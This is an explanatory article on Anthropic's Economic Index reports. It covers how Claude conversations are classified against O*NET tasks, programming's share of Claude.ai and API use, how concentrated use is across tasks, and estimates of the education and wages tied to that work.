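# Claude usage in programming and high-education work: the January 2026 Anthropic Economic Index

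## What did Anthropic measure, and how?

The Anthropic Economic Index is a series of reports and datasets on how people use Claude, the AI model from the American company Anthropic. In *The Anthropic Economic Index report*, Appel, Massenkoff and colleagues (2026) examined a week of use in November 2025 and found that software work is the largest single use of Claude, making up about a third of chat conversations and nearly half of requests from other programs. The tasks in the data also require about a year more schooling than the average task in the US economy.

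Claude is a large language model, a program trained on a very large body of text. It answers written requests, drafts documents and writes computer code. People use it in two main ways. Claude.ai is the chat product, in which a person types and Claude replies. The API (application programming interface) lets a company's software send Claude requests and receive answers, often with no person watching. Anthropic treats Claude.ai as consumer use and the API as mostly business use, though the division is rough because many people use Claude.ai for work. The API data cover only "first-party" requests, which go directly to Anthropic rather than through another company's cloud service.

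The Index began in February 2025 with *Which Economic Tasks are Performed with AI?* (Handa, Tamkin and colleagues, 2025), which matched Claude.ai conversations to a US government list of job tasks. Most of the method described below comes from that paper. The third report, *The Anthropic Economic Index report* (Appel, McCrory and colleagues, September 2025), added API data and comparisons between places. The fourth, published on 15 January 2026, added five new measures of what happens inside a conversation. The fifth, in March (Anthropic, 2026), repeated the design with a week of data from February. The sixth, in June (Anthropic, 2026), changed the sampling and surveyed users, which affects how to read the earlier figures.

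### The sample

The web edition of the January report (Anthropic, 2026) describes two random samples from 13 to 20 November 2025: one million Claude.ai conversations and one million API records. Most of the conversations ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the week was just before the release of a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5. The Claude.ai sample covers the Free, Pro and Max plans, which individuals sign up for. The report does not list among them the Team and Enterprise plans that companies buy, which Handa and colleagues had explicitly excluded, so the data probably miss much of the chat product's office use.

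The two samples use different units. In the Claude.ai sample, a unit is a whole conversation, however many turns it has. In the API sample, it is a single prompt and its response, because API requests arrive with nothing that links them to earlier ones, so some records come from the middle of a longer exchange. The difference matters a lot for programming because Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, splits a piece of work into many small API calls, and Anthropic notes that each call gets its own task label. An afternoon of coding can produce many records through the API but only one if it is done in a single Claude.ai conversation. The API percentages therefore measure shares of traffic, not shares of jobs done or of people.

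A single week also may not represent the whole year. Coursework fell from 19% of Claude.ai conversations in the November sample to 12% in the February sample, which Anthropic attributes partly to winter holidays in some countries. Usage also varies within the week, and in spring 2026 personal use rose from around 35% of chats on weekdays to just under 50% at weekends. From the June report on, Anthropic samples continuously instead.

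### From a transcript to a percentage

The Anthropic Economic Index measures Claude usage against O*NET, a US Department of Labor database that describes occupations through nearly 20,000 short statements of the tasks they involve. This approach comes from labour economics, where many models treat a job as a bundle of tasks, any of which a person or a machine might do.

Anthropic's researchers analyze the million transcripts with an in-house tool called Clio instead of reading them. Clio has Claude answer set questions about each conversation and then releases only totals. For the January report, Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered the questions.

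In a hypothetical example, the owner of a small shop has a short program that adds up each month's sales, and it stops with an error. The owner pastes the program and the error message into Claude.ai. Claude proposes a fix, the owner tries it and pastes in a second error, Claude fixes that too, and the conversation ends.

Handa and colleagues first use a small model to screen the conversation with a yes-or-no question: "Does the conversation possibly involve an occupational task?" The word "possibly" makes the filter loose, and the shop owner's request passes easily.

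Next Claude picks the O*NET task that best fits the conversation. The full list is too long for one prompt, so Handa and colleagues arranged it as a tree with 12 broad headings at the top, 474 narrower ones in the middle and 19,530 O*NET tasks at the bottom. To build the tree, they turned each task statement into a vector (a list of 768 numbers that places statements of similar meaning near each other) and grouped neighbouring statements, about 40 to a group. Claude then proposed headings for the groups, removed duplicates and sorted the tasks under the remaining headings. To classify a conversation, Claude starts at the top of the tree and must choose one option at each level, seeing only those under the branch it has already chosen. For the shop owner's conversation, it would choose information technology, then programming and debugging, then the task of modifying software to correct errors.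 That task was the most common in November 2025, with 6% of Claude.ai conversations and one in ten API records.

Assigning each conversation to a single task loses information, since people often ask for several things at once. When Handa and colleagues allowed up to three tasks per conversation, they got similar results.

Anthropic then counts the conversations and, to protect privacy, drops any cell with fewer than 15 conversations or fewer than 5 separate accounts. A cell can be a task, a country, or a task within a country. If only a dozen conversations in the shop owner's country had been about software errors that week, the published data would omit the figure for that task in that country. Rare tasks are dropped too, so a task's absence from the data means that few sampled conversations matched it, and possibly none.

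Handa and colleagues then converted the task counts into counts for occupations. Many O*NET tasks belong to one occupation, but some belong to several, and in those cases they divided the conversations evenly. If two occupations shared the shop owner's task, each would get half a conversation. The even split is a convention, since nothing in the transcript supports it over any other split.

Finally, each occupation belongs to one of 22 major groups in the official US classification. Programmers, software developers and data specialists all belong to the Computer and Mathematical group, so a conversation split between two of them counts in full toward that group. Anthropic's *Data Documentation* (2026) gives each major group's share as a percentage of the classified tasks, which leaves out conversations that received no task or that the privacy rule removed.

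The shop owner has now added one conversation to the programmers' column.

Anthropic also sorts conversations without O*NET. Claude groups them by what the user asked for and describes each group. Each of these "request clusters" must meet a stricter privacy rule of at least 500 conversations from at least 250 accounts. The cluster for developing, debugging and optimizing software held 147,984 of the Claude.ai conversations, and the shop owner's conversation would be among them.

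### Automation and augmentation

The same O*NET task can involve very different amounts of human effort, so Anthropic has, since its first report, given each conversation a second label for how the user and Claude worked together. This label is one of five types, which are grouped into two families.

In automation, Claude completes a task with little input from the user. In a "directive" conversation, the user hands over the task and takes the result. One example from Handa and colleagues is a request to format technical documentation. In a "feedback loop", the user mostly reports what happened when they tried Claude's answer, as the shop owner did by pasting in one error message and then another.

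Augmentation covers uses in which the user stays involved in the thinking. In "task iteration", the user and Claude refine something together, as when a user asks for a marketing strategy and then asks for concrete metrics to be added. In "learning", the user asks for an explanation, such as how neural networks work. In "validation", the user asks Claude to check work they have already done.

In November 2025, 52% of Claude.ai conversations counted as augmentation, 45% as automation, and 3% as neither. On the API, about three-quarters of records were automation.

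The line between automation and augmentation is debatable. The shop owner ran the program twice and reported back each time, which is more work than many people put into a conversation that counts as learning. The labels also cover only what happens in the chat. Handa and colleagues point out that users may rework Claude's answer elsewhere, in which case the true share of augmentation is higher than measured. The classifier also changed between reports, from Claude Sonnet 4 for the August 2025 data to Sonnet 4.5 for the November data, and augmentation rose by five percentage points over those three months. Anthropic had earlier found that changing the model tends to affect the labels only modestly, but five points is not a large shift either, so some of it could come from the new classifier.

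### The five new measures

Appel and colleagues call their additions "economic primitives", meaning simple measures that other researchers can combine into larger ones. There are five, and because two of them have several parts, Claude answers nine questions about each conversation.

The first is complexity. An O*NET task such as debugging may mean repairing one line or reorganizing an entire codebase, and the two have very different effects on how many programmers a firm needs. To measure this, Claude estimates how long the work would take a competent professional without AI and how long it takes with AI, and judges whether the conversation contains more than one task.

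The report measures skill because economists have long asked whether new technologies replace less expert workers while making experts more valuable. Claude judges whether the user could have done the task alone and how many years of schooling a reader would need to understand the user's text and Claude's reply.

The report classifies Claude usage by purpose, as work, coursework or personal use. Effects on jobs should come mainly from use at work, while coursework may give some indication of where future workers are picking up skills with AI.

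Autonomy is how much the user leaves Claude to decide, on a scale from 1 to 5. A task can be highly automated but low in autonomy. For example, when a user asks Claude to translate a paragraph into French, the user does nothing further, but Claude has little to decide.

Success is Claude's judgement of whether it completed the task. Appel and colleagues measure it to learn whether AI can do a task at all and to estimate how many attempts, and therefore how much money, the task would take.

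The January 2026 Anthropic Economic Index gives averages for the whole Claude.ai sample. It also gives them for two clusters of requests, software development and everyday personal life, to show how much kinds of use differ.

| Measure | What Claude estimates | All of Claude.ai | Software development | Personal life |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complexity | Time for a professional without AI | 3.1 hours | 3.3 hours | 1.8 hours |
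| Complexity | Time with AI | 15.4 minutes | 15.8 minutes | 14.7 minutes |
| Complexity | More than one task in the conversation | 9% | 8% | 10% |
| Skill | User could have done it alone | 88% | 82% | 96% |
| Skill | Schooling needed to understand the user's text | 12.2 years | 13.8 years | 9.1 years |
| Skill | Schooling needed to understand Claude's text | 12.2 years | 13.8 years | 9.4 years |
| Purpose | Conversation is for work | 46% | 64% | 17% |
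| Autonomy | Decisions left to Claude (1 to 5) | 3.4 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Success | Claude completed the task | 67% | 61% | 78% |

Among these measures, purpose and schooling differ widely between software and personal requests, while autonomy and the time spent with AI differ little. The shop owner's repair might be classified as a successful work task that would take a professional an hour, took ten minutes with Claude, and was beyond what the owner could have done alone.

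### How well do the labels hold up?

Every number in that table comes from Claude's judgment of transcripts. For privacy reasons, Anthropic's staff may read only conversations on which a user has sent feedback, which limits their ability to check those judgments by reading the same transcripts.

Handa and colleagues read 150 such conversations to check the task labels. They judged the label acceptable in 95.3% of cases at the top of the tree, 91.3% in the middle and 86% at the level of single O*NET tasks. Claude had picked the best of the five interaction types in 90.7% of 150 cases. Handa and colleagues acknowledge that people who send feedback may not be typical users. These tests also used an earlier generation of Claude.

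A second test in the same paper better shows which figures are reliable. Handa and colleagues grouped about 2.8 million conversations into clusters, then assigned O*NET tasks to the clusters instead of to single conversations. If the method is sound, the two approaches should give similar results. For the major occupational groups they did, with a correlation of at least 0.95 (1 would be perfect agreement). The lowest correlation was 0.70 for occupations and 0.47 for single tasks. One cause of the weaker agreement is that O*NET lists near-duplicates as separate tasks, such as troubleshooting a faulty system and carrying out initial debugging, and Claude may choose either for the same request. Near-duplicates tend to belong to the same major group, so the error mostly cancels out at that level.

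The large share of Computer and Mathematical work is therefore a fairly solid finding, but any ranking of individual tasks is much less reliable. Anthropic usually measures how concentrated use is by the top-ten share, the percentage of conversations that fall under the ten most common O*NET tasks. This measure depends on the less reliable task-level results.

The evidence for the five new measures is thinner. For Claude.ai, Appel and colleagues compared Claude's answers with a human researcher's on a small set of transcripts with user feedback. For the API, they used Anthropic's own requests and synthetic ones, and they acknowledge that neither fully resembles real traffic. They rewrote or dropped questions that performed badly, and found that Claude's answers to a simple question about success matched human ratings better than its answers to an elaborate one. They had Claude reason in writing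 before estimating the two times and autonomy, because this substantially improved its answers. The two time questions come almost unchanged from earlier Anthropic work, in which Claude's estimates correlated with the actual time spent on software tasks. The schooling estimate also has some outside support, since occupations whose tasks draw prompts with higher estimates employ more people with a bachelor's degree.

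Appel and colleagues claim "directional accuracy" for their measurements, and their validation chapter gives no agreement rates like those in the 2025 paper. If one kind of conversation scores higher than another on years of schooling, it is probably more demanding, but the number of years should not be treated as exact. They suspect that Claude somewhat underestimates the years for many tasks. By this standard, the table supports the claim that software requests fail more often than personal ones, but not the claim that Claude succeeds 67% of the time.

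Even comparisons between subjects need some care, because errors can skew the results in different directions for different subjects. This is most likely to affect the measure of success. A user whose program still fails tends to return with another error message, so the transcript shows the failure, but a user who gets useless advice about sleep may never mention it. That difference could explain part of the gap between 61% and 78%, though nobody has measured how much. Another concern is that Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded the conversations and had itself conducted most of them.

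### Whose work is it?

The shop owner is not a programmer, but the conversation counts towards a programmer's task. Handa and colleagues acknowledge that some questions about nutrition come from dietitians and others from people planning their own dinner, and that getting instructions for a basic omelette does not make someone a chef. Among the software conversations in the table, 64% were for work, so more than a third were for study or private projects. Even the 64% includes people like the shop owner, who write a little code as part of another job.

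The best evidence on the size of this gap comes from a spring 2026 survey in which Anthropic asked Claude users for their occupations and linked the answers of about 9,700 people to their use. Managers were 23% of respondents, but management tasks made up only 4% of sessions, so managers evidently use Claude mostly for other tasks. Computer and Mathematical occupations accounted for roughly 30% of respondents and a similar share of use. This gives some support to the programming result, but it doesn't prove that the programmers were the ones doing the programming. The survey also left out infrequent users and could not control who chose to answer.

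The Index counts conversations rather than people, so someone who opens twenty conversations in a week has twenty chances of entering the sample. This seems to have little effect on the occupational results. When Handa and colleagues counted accounts instead of conversations, the shares of the major occupational groups barely changed.

O*NET also has limitations. It describes American jobs, while people use Claude worldwide. It also changes slowly, so work newly created by AI has no matching entry and ends up under the closest existing one.

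The most serious gap for anyone who wants to draw conclusions about jobs is that the data don't cover what happens after a conversation ends. Anthropic can't see whether a shop owner kept using a program Claude repaired or gave up and did the sums by hand. For some occupations, a guess is fairly safe. Anthropic thinks that when Claude enters data from a document, it probably replaces typing a clerk would have done. But some conversations match the O*NET task of giving a lecture, and the teacher may still have to spend just as long in front of the class.

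## How much of Claude's use is programming?

In November 2025, tasks from the Computer and Mathematical occupational group made up 34% of Claude.ai conversations and 46% of API records, and most of those tasks involved coding. The second-largest group on Claude.ai was Educational Instruction and Library at 15%, mostly coursework and teaching materials. On the API, it was Office and Administrative Support at 13%. Anthropic gives these shares in the first chapter of the January report and slightly higher ones in the second, so the table has both.

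| Occupational group | Claude.ai, first chapter | Claude.ai, second chapter | API, first chapter | API, second chapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer and Mathematical | 34% | 36% | 46% | 52% |
| Educational Instruction and Library | 15% | 16% | – | 4% |
| Arts, Design, Entertainment, Sports and Media | – | 11% | – | 6% |
| Office and Administrative Support | – | 8% | 13% | 15% |
| The other 18 groups together | – | about 29% | – | about 23% |

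A dash marks a share that Anthropic charts but does not state in the text. The last row is 100% minus the four named groups' shares, and rounding could shift it by up to two points.

Most of those 18 groups are small. According to eWeek's *Anthropic's AI Usage Study* (2025), science accounted for a little over 7% of Claude.ai conversations in August 2025, while management accounted for about 3%, as did business and finance. Science's share then fell on both platforms between August and November. The share for arts and media rose in chat, where people asked for more copyediting and fiction. Chat use is also spread across more small groups, such as healthcare and social service, because users ask for advice on personal matters.

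Office work's share of API use grew by three percentage points in the same three months. It consists of many small uses. The largest that Anthropic lists is writing cold sales emails to other businesses, at 0.47% of API records, followed by drafting replies to business correspondence (0.28%), running invoice systems (0.24%), sorting emails into categories (0.23%) and managing calendars (0.16%). Together these five make up about 1.4% of records, less than a seventh of the share for fixing software errors.

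In a summary of the August data, Anthropic (2025) found software engineering well ahead of every other use in almost every country and US state, so programming's lead does not come only from a few technology centres.

### Why the two chapters disagree

Anthropic does not explain why the same group's share rises from 34% in one chapter to 36% in the next, or from 46% to 52%. The most likely reason is that the chapters use different denominators. Group shares in the dataset are percentages of classified tasks only, whereas Anthropic gives a single task's share as a percentage of the whole sample. If the first chapter divides by all conversations and the second only by those with a usable task label, every group's share should rise by the same factor.

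The published numbers pass that test. On Claude.ai, 34 divided by 36 and 15 divided by 16 are both about 0.94, which would mean that about 6% of conversations had no usable label. On the API, 46 divided by 52 is 0.88 and 13 divided by 15 is 0.87, so the unlabelled share would be around 12%. Rounding makes this a loose test, but most other explanations, such as a change in which tasks count as programming, would not change the coding and office work shares by the same proportion.

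An unlabelled 6% is also plausible, because the privacy rule removes the rarest tasks. Only a little over 3,000 of O*NET's tasks appear in the Claude.ai data. If the missing 16,000 or so averaged four each, they would make up about 6% of a million conversations.

The choice of denominator doesn't affect the finding that programming is the largest use, but it matters for trends, because changes between samples are often only a percentage point or two. It also moves the figure far more than chance does, since with a million conversations the random error on a share of 35% is about a tenth of a percentage point.

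### Compared with the workforce

Computer and Mathematical occupations make up about 4% of US jobs, according to the figure Anthropic used in June 2026. The group's share of Claude.ai conversations (34%) is between eight and nine times its share of jobs, and its share of API records (46%) is more than eleven times.

*Who Uses AI?* (Yin and Ogut, 2026) makes the same comparison for every occupation. It divides an occupation's share of conversations by its share of US employment, so a ratio of 1 means the occupation is as common on Claude as in the workforce. It uses a slightly lower employment figure for the computer group, 3.4%, which would raise the January report's ratio for chat to ten. Food preparation workers hold 8.8% of US jobs, but tasks from their occupations make up 0.7% of conversations, a ratio of about one-twelfth. Transportation, production and construction are also far below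 1. Management is closer, with 7% of jobs and, in spring 2026, 4% of Claude sessions.

Some mismatch between AI use and employment is inevitable, since a chat program can't do manual work. But the mismatch extends well beyond manual jobs. Yin and Ogut ranked detailed occupations by AI use and by employment, and the two rankings had a correlation of at most 0.33 on any platform measure they tried.

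The ratio compares conversations from all over the world with American jobs, and its numerator includes coding by people in other jobs and coding for study or private projects. It therefore does not show that a programmer uses Claude eight or ten times as much as the average worker.

Counting only work conversations would probably make the imbalance larger, though. Work accounted for 46% of all Claude.ai conversations but 64% of those in the software cluster. If that 64% held for the whole Computer and Mathematical group, programming for work would be about 22% of all conversations, or nearly half of all work conversations. This estimate is rough because the cluster and the occupational group do not contain exactly the same conversations.

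Yin and Ogut point out that prices, product launches, business contracts and competitors all affect who uses a platform. A high ratio alone therefore doesn't show whether programmers are common on Claude because AI suits their work unusually well, because Anthropic has built and sold products for them, or both.

### A few tasks account for much of the use

The ten most common tasks made up 24% of use on Claude.ai and 32% on the API in November. More than 3,000 O*NET tasks appear in the chat data, so if people used Claude equally for all of them, any ten would make up about 0.3% of conversations. Most of the common tasks involve code. The most common on both platforms is modifying software to correct errors, which accounts for 6% of conversations and 10% of API records. That is more than a sixth of all programming in chat and more than a fifth on the API.

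Anthropic describes the distribution as a power law, meaning that the share of the task at rank *r* is a constant divided by *r* raised to some fixed power. If that power were 1 and the leading task had 6% of conversations, the second would have 3%, the third 2%, the tenth 0.6% and the thousandth 0.006%. A few tasks therefore have large shares, and a long tail of others each get almost nothing.

Claude's use fits the simplest case only approximately. If the most common task makes up 6% of use, the simplest case predicts that the top ten tasks make up about 18%. The actual share is 24%, so the tasks ranked just below the first are more common than predicted. On the API, where the most common task makes up 10% of use, the predicted top-ten share is about 29%, close to the actual 32%.

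Most tasks each account for a tiny share of Claude's use. *What Work is AI Actually Doing?* (2025), which uses an earlier release of the Index data, found that the median task had a share of 0.006%, while the largest had 4.8%, about 800 times as much. Three-quarters of tasks were below 0.017%. In the August 2025 data, Anthropic found that the least-used 80% of tasks accounted for only 12.7% of Claude.ai use and 10.5% of API use. The Gini coefficient, which is 0 when all tasks have equal shares and close to 1 when one task accounts for nearly all use, was 0.84 for Claude.ai and 0.86 for the API.

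Anthropic finds it striking that two platforms with such different users have nearly the same concentration, and suggests that the concentration on both reflects how well AI fits each task. It adds that one obstacle can be enough to keep a task from becoming a common use of Claude. The task may need better reasoning than Claude is capable of, company data that Claude cannot reach, or a regulator's approval that nobody has obtained. Claude may therefore get almost no use even for a task that suits it in every other way, which would help explain why use drops so steeply after the top tasks.

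Part of the concentration may come from the method, however. Yin and Ogut cite work by Bick, Blandin, Deming and Schumacher, who compared task shares from chat logs with what workers reported in a survey. The top 5% of tasks accounted for 57% of AI use in the chat data but 19% in the survey. Bick et al. attribute the gap to classifiers putting too many conversations under generic tasks. For example, the classifiers matched more than 15% of OpenAI chats to editing written materials or documents, a task that belongs to occupations employing only 1.6% of workers. Claude's data rely on a similar matching step, so the true top-ten share could be a good deal lower than 24%. Use would still be uneven, since even in the survey the top 5% of tasks had almost four times the share they would have if use were spread equally across tasks.

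O*NET's near-duplicate entries have the opposite effect, because they split debugging between several tasks. The software request cluster, which does not depend on O*NET, contained about 15% of Claude.ai conversations, more than twice the share of the largest O*NET task. The top-ten share is therefore much more useful for comparing samples than as an absolute measure of how narrow Claude's use is.

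### The trend since January 2025

The next table follows both measures through successive samples. "Programming" stands for the Computer and Mathematical group, and API data begin in August 2025.

| Sample | Programming, Claude.ai | Top-ten share, Claude.ai | Programming, API | Top-ten share, API |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | 37–40% | 21% | no data | no data |
| March 2025 | 40% | – | no data | no data |
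| August 2025 | 36% | 23% | 44% | 28% |
| November 2025 | 34% | 24% | 46% | 32% |
| February 2026 | 35% | 19% | – | 33% |

The January range is from Anthropic's summary of the September report, which puts programming at 37% to 40% since December 2024. The August figure of 36% is from the full report by Appel and colleagues.

On these numbers, programming's share of chat conversations peaked in March 2025, fell by about six points by November and then levelled off. Education offset much of that decline, growing from 9% of conversations in January 2025 to 15% in November. Meanwhile, programming's share of API use rose.

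The levelling off is less certain than it looks, because the January report gives two figures, 34% in its first chapter and 36% in its second. Anthropic's figure for February 2026 is 35%, a small increase from the first or a small decrease from the second. A decrease agrees better with Anthropic's description of coding as still leaving Claude.ai.

Anthropic also states that the group's share had risen by 14% on the API and fallen by 18% on Claude.ai since August 2025. The direction of both changes is consistent with the rest of the evidence, but their size is doubtful because it is hard to reconcile with the other published figures. On Claude.ai, a fall of 18% from August's 36% would leave about 30%, and a fall of 18 percentage points would leave 18%. For the share to be 35% after an 18% fall, it would have to have been about 43% in August. That could be right if Anthropic counted only classified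 conversations, but then about 16% of the August conversations would have lacked a usable label, against roughly 6% in November. On the API, a 14% rise from August's 44% gives 50%, which lies between the two November figures of 46% and 52%.

Yin and Ogut calculate from the same public data that programming's share of Claude.ai conversations rose over the whole period, whereas Anthropic's figures show a fall. In Yin and Ogut's calculation, the share rose from 28% in the first release to 36% in the third, then fell to 32% in the fifth, which covers February 2026. Office and administrative work moved six points in the opposite direction. They build their shares up from detailed occupations, and how they divide tasks among those occupations may be why their starting point is so much lower than Anthropic's. Both sources put programming at about a third of conversations, and lower in February 2026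 than in August 2025.

Individual occupations have shifted more than the major groups. Yin and Ogut divided occupations into four equal bands by their measured exposure to AI, and 42% were in a different band in the fifth release than in the first, even though the rankings of occupations in consecutive releases have correlations of 0.92 or higher. They attribute this mainly to changes in who was using Claude, and for what, after product launches such as Claude Code, and less to improvements in the models.

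### From the chat window to Claude Code

A programmer who uses Claude.ai typically pastes in some code and copies the result back into the program. Claude Code makes this copying unnecessary because it works directly on the programmer's files. It can read the existing code, make changes, run tests and try again if they fail. Anthropic reports that by February 2026, Claude Code had grown to a large share of the sampled API traffic.

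This change affects the top-ten share on both platforms. A programmer with ten bugs to fix might have ten chat conversations, all labelled as modifying software to correct errors, the most common task. When those conversations disappear from Claude.ai, that task's share falls, and so does the top-ten share.

On the API, each repair might take 20 calls, so the same ten bugs produce 200 records, each with its own label. Only some of those records count as debugging. A call that reads old code may count as analysing a system, one that runs a test may count as quality assurance, and one that explains the change may count as writing documentation.

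A made-up sample shows how much those labels affect the share of the ten most common tasks. It starts with 1,000 API records, of which 460 are programming and 320 fall under the top ten tasks, matching the November percentages. Adding 200 new programming records raises programming from 46% to 55%. If all 200 carried the debugging label, the top-ten share would rise from 32% to 43%. If only about a third of them fell under the top ten tasks, that share would stay at 32% despite the growth in programming.

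The real figures resemble the second case. Programming's share of API use grew while the top-ten share barely moved, from 32% in November to 33% in February. The top-ten share can stay flat while programming, split into smaller pieces, makes up more of the traffic, so a flat share doesn't show that businesses were spreading their use over more kinds of work. Other business uses also grew. The shares of sales outreach and automated trading each at least doubled over the same period.

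On Claude.ai the top-ten share fell by five points in those three months. Anthropic attributes part of this to coding moving to the API, but that part is probably small. Programming's share of chat went from 34% or 36% to 35%, so the move can directly explain only about one point, unless the remaining coding also became more varied. The rest has more to do with a change in users. Coursework fell, and personal use rose from 35% to 42% of conversations as new, more casual users signed up. They asked about sports, product comparisons and home maintenance, which are spread over many O*NET tasks.

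### The June 2026 figures

As of mid-November 2026, the June report was the latest in the series. Anthropic's data page for the Index listed 26 June as its last update, and the newer studies on Anthropic's *Economics* page covered other subjects, such as robots and how scientists use Claude. The most recent figures on programming are therefore about half a year old.

Anthropic said alongside its survey that programming made up roughly 30% of use, compared with 35% in February. The decline may not be real, because Anthropic had changed its sampling and how it grouped its products. It also gave no new top-ten share in the main text, so it is unclear whether the February drop in that share lasted.

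Programming looks even smaller by a new measure in the June report. Anthropic had Claude identify the main thing each conversation produced, in both ordinary chat and Cowork, a newer product for longer tasks that Claude carries out largely on its own. Code and other technical work, such as apps and scripts, was the main output of about a sixth of these conversations. Explanations alone accounted for 17%, documents and reports for 15%, and guidance for 11%.

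The shares of a sixth and a third differ because one measure classifies conversations by task and the other by what they produce. When someone asks why a program keeps crashing and Claude explains the cause, the conversation counts as a programming task, but its output is an explanation. The figures by output also exclude Claude Code, where much of the coding now happens. Some people use Claude Code to write blog posts, with a median of one human prompt per session, compared with 13 rounds of back-and-forth for a blog post in chat or Cowork. Counting Claude Code sessions would therefore be a poor way to measure programming use.

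Conversations also differ greatly in their number of tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes. Anthropic found that work conversations that built an app used more than three times as many tokens as the median conversation, while a typical explanation used about a fifth as many. One app therefore takes at least as much processing as 15 explanations, so programming probably accounts for a larger share of Claude's computing than of its conversations.

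## How educated is the work that people bring to Claude?

Anthropic publishes two estimates of the schooling involved in Claude use. The first, task education, is the schooling that usually goes with a job task. It averages 14.4 years for tasks that appear in the Claude.ai data, compared with 13.2 years for tasks across the US economy. The second, prompt education, is the schooling needed to understand the user's text. It averaged 12.2 years in November 2025 and 11.9 in February 2026.

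The two can differ widely for the same conversation. The shop owner's request matched a programmer's task, so its task education would be fairly high, but the message might be one plain sentence above a pasted error, which takes much less schooling to read.

Anthropic's wording makes it easy to confuse the education estimates for prompts and tasks. Its data documentation describes the prompt estimate as "Estimated years of human education required for the task", and its summary of the January report refers to tasks "that require a college degree" where the figures are for prompts. The documentation lists no variable for task education, so anyone who wants to check the 14.4 figure has to rebuild the estimate.

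### How Anthropic estimates task education

O*NET has no education figure for individual tasks, so Anthropic trained a model to predict one. An existing language model, all-mpnet-base-v2, first turned each task statement into a vector, as in the method for building the task tree. Anthropic then fitted a ridge regression to predict years of schooling from the vectors, using the Bureau of Labor Statistics' education figure for each task's occupation as the target.

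The prediction for a task is a constant plus a weighted sum of the numbers in its vector. If *y* is the occupation's schooling, *x* the task's vector, *b* the constant and *w* the list of weights, ridge regression chooses *b* and *w* to minimize

sum over tasks of (*y* − *b* − *w*·*x*)² + λ × (sum of the squared weights)

The first part is the squared error, as in ordinary regression. The second is a penalty on large weights, and λ sets its strength. The penalty makes the model less likely to fit quirks of individual task statements.

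The model applies the same weights to every task, so a task's prediction can differ a lot from the schooling of its own occupation. Legal secretary, for example, is a 12-year (high school) occupation. But the model predicts 17.7 years for one of its tasks, searching legal publications and databases for laws and rulings that bear on a case, because the task's description resembles the work of lawyers and paralegals.

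This example also shows a weakness in the measure. According to O*NET, legal secretaries do this task, and their occupation requires 12 years of schooling, so 17.7 years can't be the minimum the task requires. That figure is closer to the schooling of people whose job descriptions contain similar statements. The model also predicts 18.7 years, more than a master's degree usually takes, for a technical writer's task of following developments in a field to see what needs revising.

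Schooling also differs from skill. Anthropic points out that its model predicts a low level of schooling for an electrician's task of connecting wires to circuit breakers, though economists who study expertise would rate that task highly. A high average for Claude's tasks therefore means that they resemble work done by people with more schooling, not necessarily that they are harder.

The ridge penalty may make the gap between 14.4 and 13.2 look smaller than it is, because it pulls predictions towards the overall average.

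### What the 14.4 years describe

In the US, a high school diploma takes 12 years of schooling, an associate's degree (a two-year college degree) takes 14 and a bachelor's takes 16. Anthropic equates the 14.4-year average for Claude tasks with an associate's degree. The economy's 13.2 years is about one year of college. Claude's average is more than a year and a half short of a bachelor's degree, so saying that its typical task requires "advanced education" would overstate the finding. Some tasks are well above the average, as the legal example shows.

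The average also doesn't describe the typical conversation. In the chart that goes with these figures, Appel and colleagues weight all O*NET tasks by employment, then show the same distribution for only the tasks that appear in Claude.ai data. The two averages almost certainly use the same weights. If so, a task needs at least 15 conversations to be included, but any beyond that don't increase its weight. Modifying software to correct errors, which has about 60,000 conversations in the sample, would get no extra weight for its popularity.

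Suppose Claude's data contained only two tasks, with these invented numbers. Fixing software has 16 years of schooling, 60,000 conversations and a million workers, while answering customers' questions has 12 years, 500 conversations and three million workers. The average schooling is 13 years when weighted by employment and almost 16 when weighted by conversations. With other tasks, weighting by employment could give the higher average.

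Programming has only a modest effect on the 14.4-year figure, because computer occupations hold about 4% of US jobs. The figure therefore also reflects people's use of Claude in other parts of the economy for tasks that require above-average schooling.

The measure also barely reflects changes in what people use Claude for most. If a million new users asked about sports results, the average would hardly move, provided the old tasks still appeared. The average does depend on sample size, because a larger sample brings more rare tasks over the threshold of 15. If every O*NET task passed it, the average for Claude would equal the economy's 13.2 years. A lower average in a future report might therefore mean only that Anthropic had sampled more conversations.

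Anthropic also concludes that people tend to use Claude more for tasks that require higher education. The 14.4-year figure can't establish this, because it measures which tasks appear and not how often. That requires measures that count conversations, such as the education level of prompts and the pay of the matched occupations.

### How hard the prompts are to read

Prompt education is an average over 999,875 Claude.ai conversations from November 2025, almost the whole sample, and each conversation counts once. In its June 2026 report, Anthropic calls this estimate a reading level, which is a better name.

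Reading level varies a great deal with what people want Claude to produce. In the June data, the average prompt for an academic paper takes more than 16 years of schooling to understand, and 15% of those conversations are at 20 years or above, the level of a PhD. Prompts for recipes or personal guidance take fewer than 10 years. A prompt's reading level is weak evidence of the person's own education, since someone with a doctorate may ask for a pancake recipe and a first-year student may paste in a journal article.

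The average prompt in November took 12.2 years of education to understand, which is about a high school education. That this is lower than the 13.2 years for US tasks doesn't show that people bring Claude easier work than the economy contains. The prompt figure is based on the wording of messages and averaged over conversations, while the US figure is based on workers' schooling and averaged over jobs. The two estimates also came from different models. For the same reasons, the difference between 12.2 and 14.4 isn't meaningful.

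The finding that occupations with harder prompts employ more graduates uses data from US census surveys for 2022 and 2023. For each occupation, Anthropic averaged the prompt education of the conversations matched to its tasks and compared that average with the share of its workers aged 25 and over who have at least a bachelor's degree.

This is decent evidence that the estimates rank occupations sensibly, but it doesn't confirm that the estimated years of education are correct. If Claude's estimate for every prompt were two years too low, the ranking would be the same. Anthropic also sorts the data into 20 equal groups and plots only each group's average, which hides how far individual occupations differ from the pattern.

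The check doesn't cover task education. A similar test there would be partly circular, since Anthropic trained the task-education model on the schooling of occupations. A better test would be to have people who do the jobs rate how much schooling each task needs.

### What the matched jobs pay

The March 2026 report values each task at the average hourly wage of the US workers who do it. When several occupations share a task, Anthropic averages their wages, giving more weight to occupations that employ more people or whose workers spend more of their time on the task. For example, computing the moisture or salt content of food products belongs only to food science technicians, so its value is their average wage of $26.15 an hour.

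Business Data Solutions' *Anthropic Economic Index report 5* (2026), a summary of the March report, lists the averages by sample. These averages weight each task by how much people use it, so this measure, unlike task education, reflects the volume of conversations.

| Sample | Claude.ai | API |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | $49.30 | no data |
| August 2025 | $48.90 | $50.50 |
| November 2025 | $48.30 | $50.40 |
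| February 2026 | $47.90 | $50.70 |

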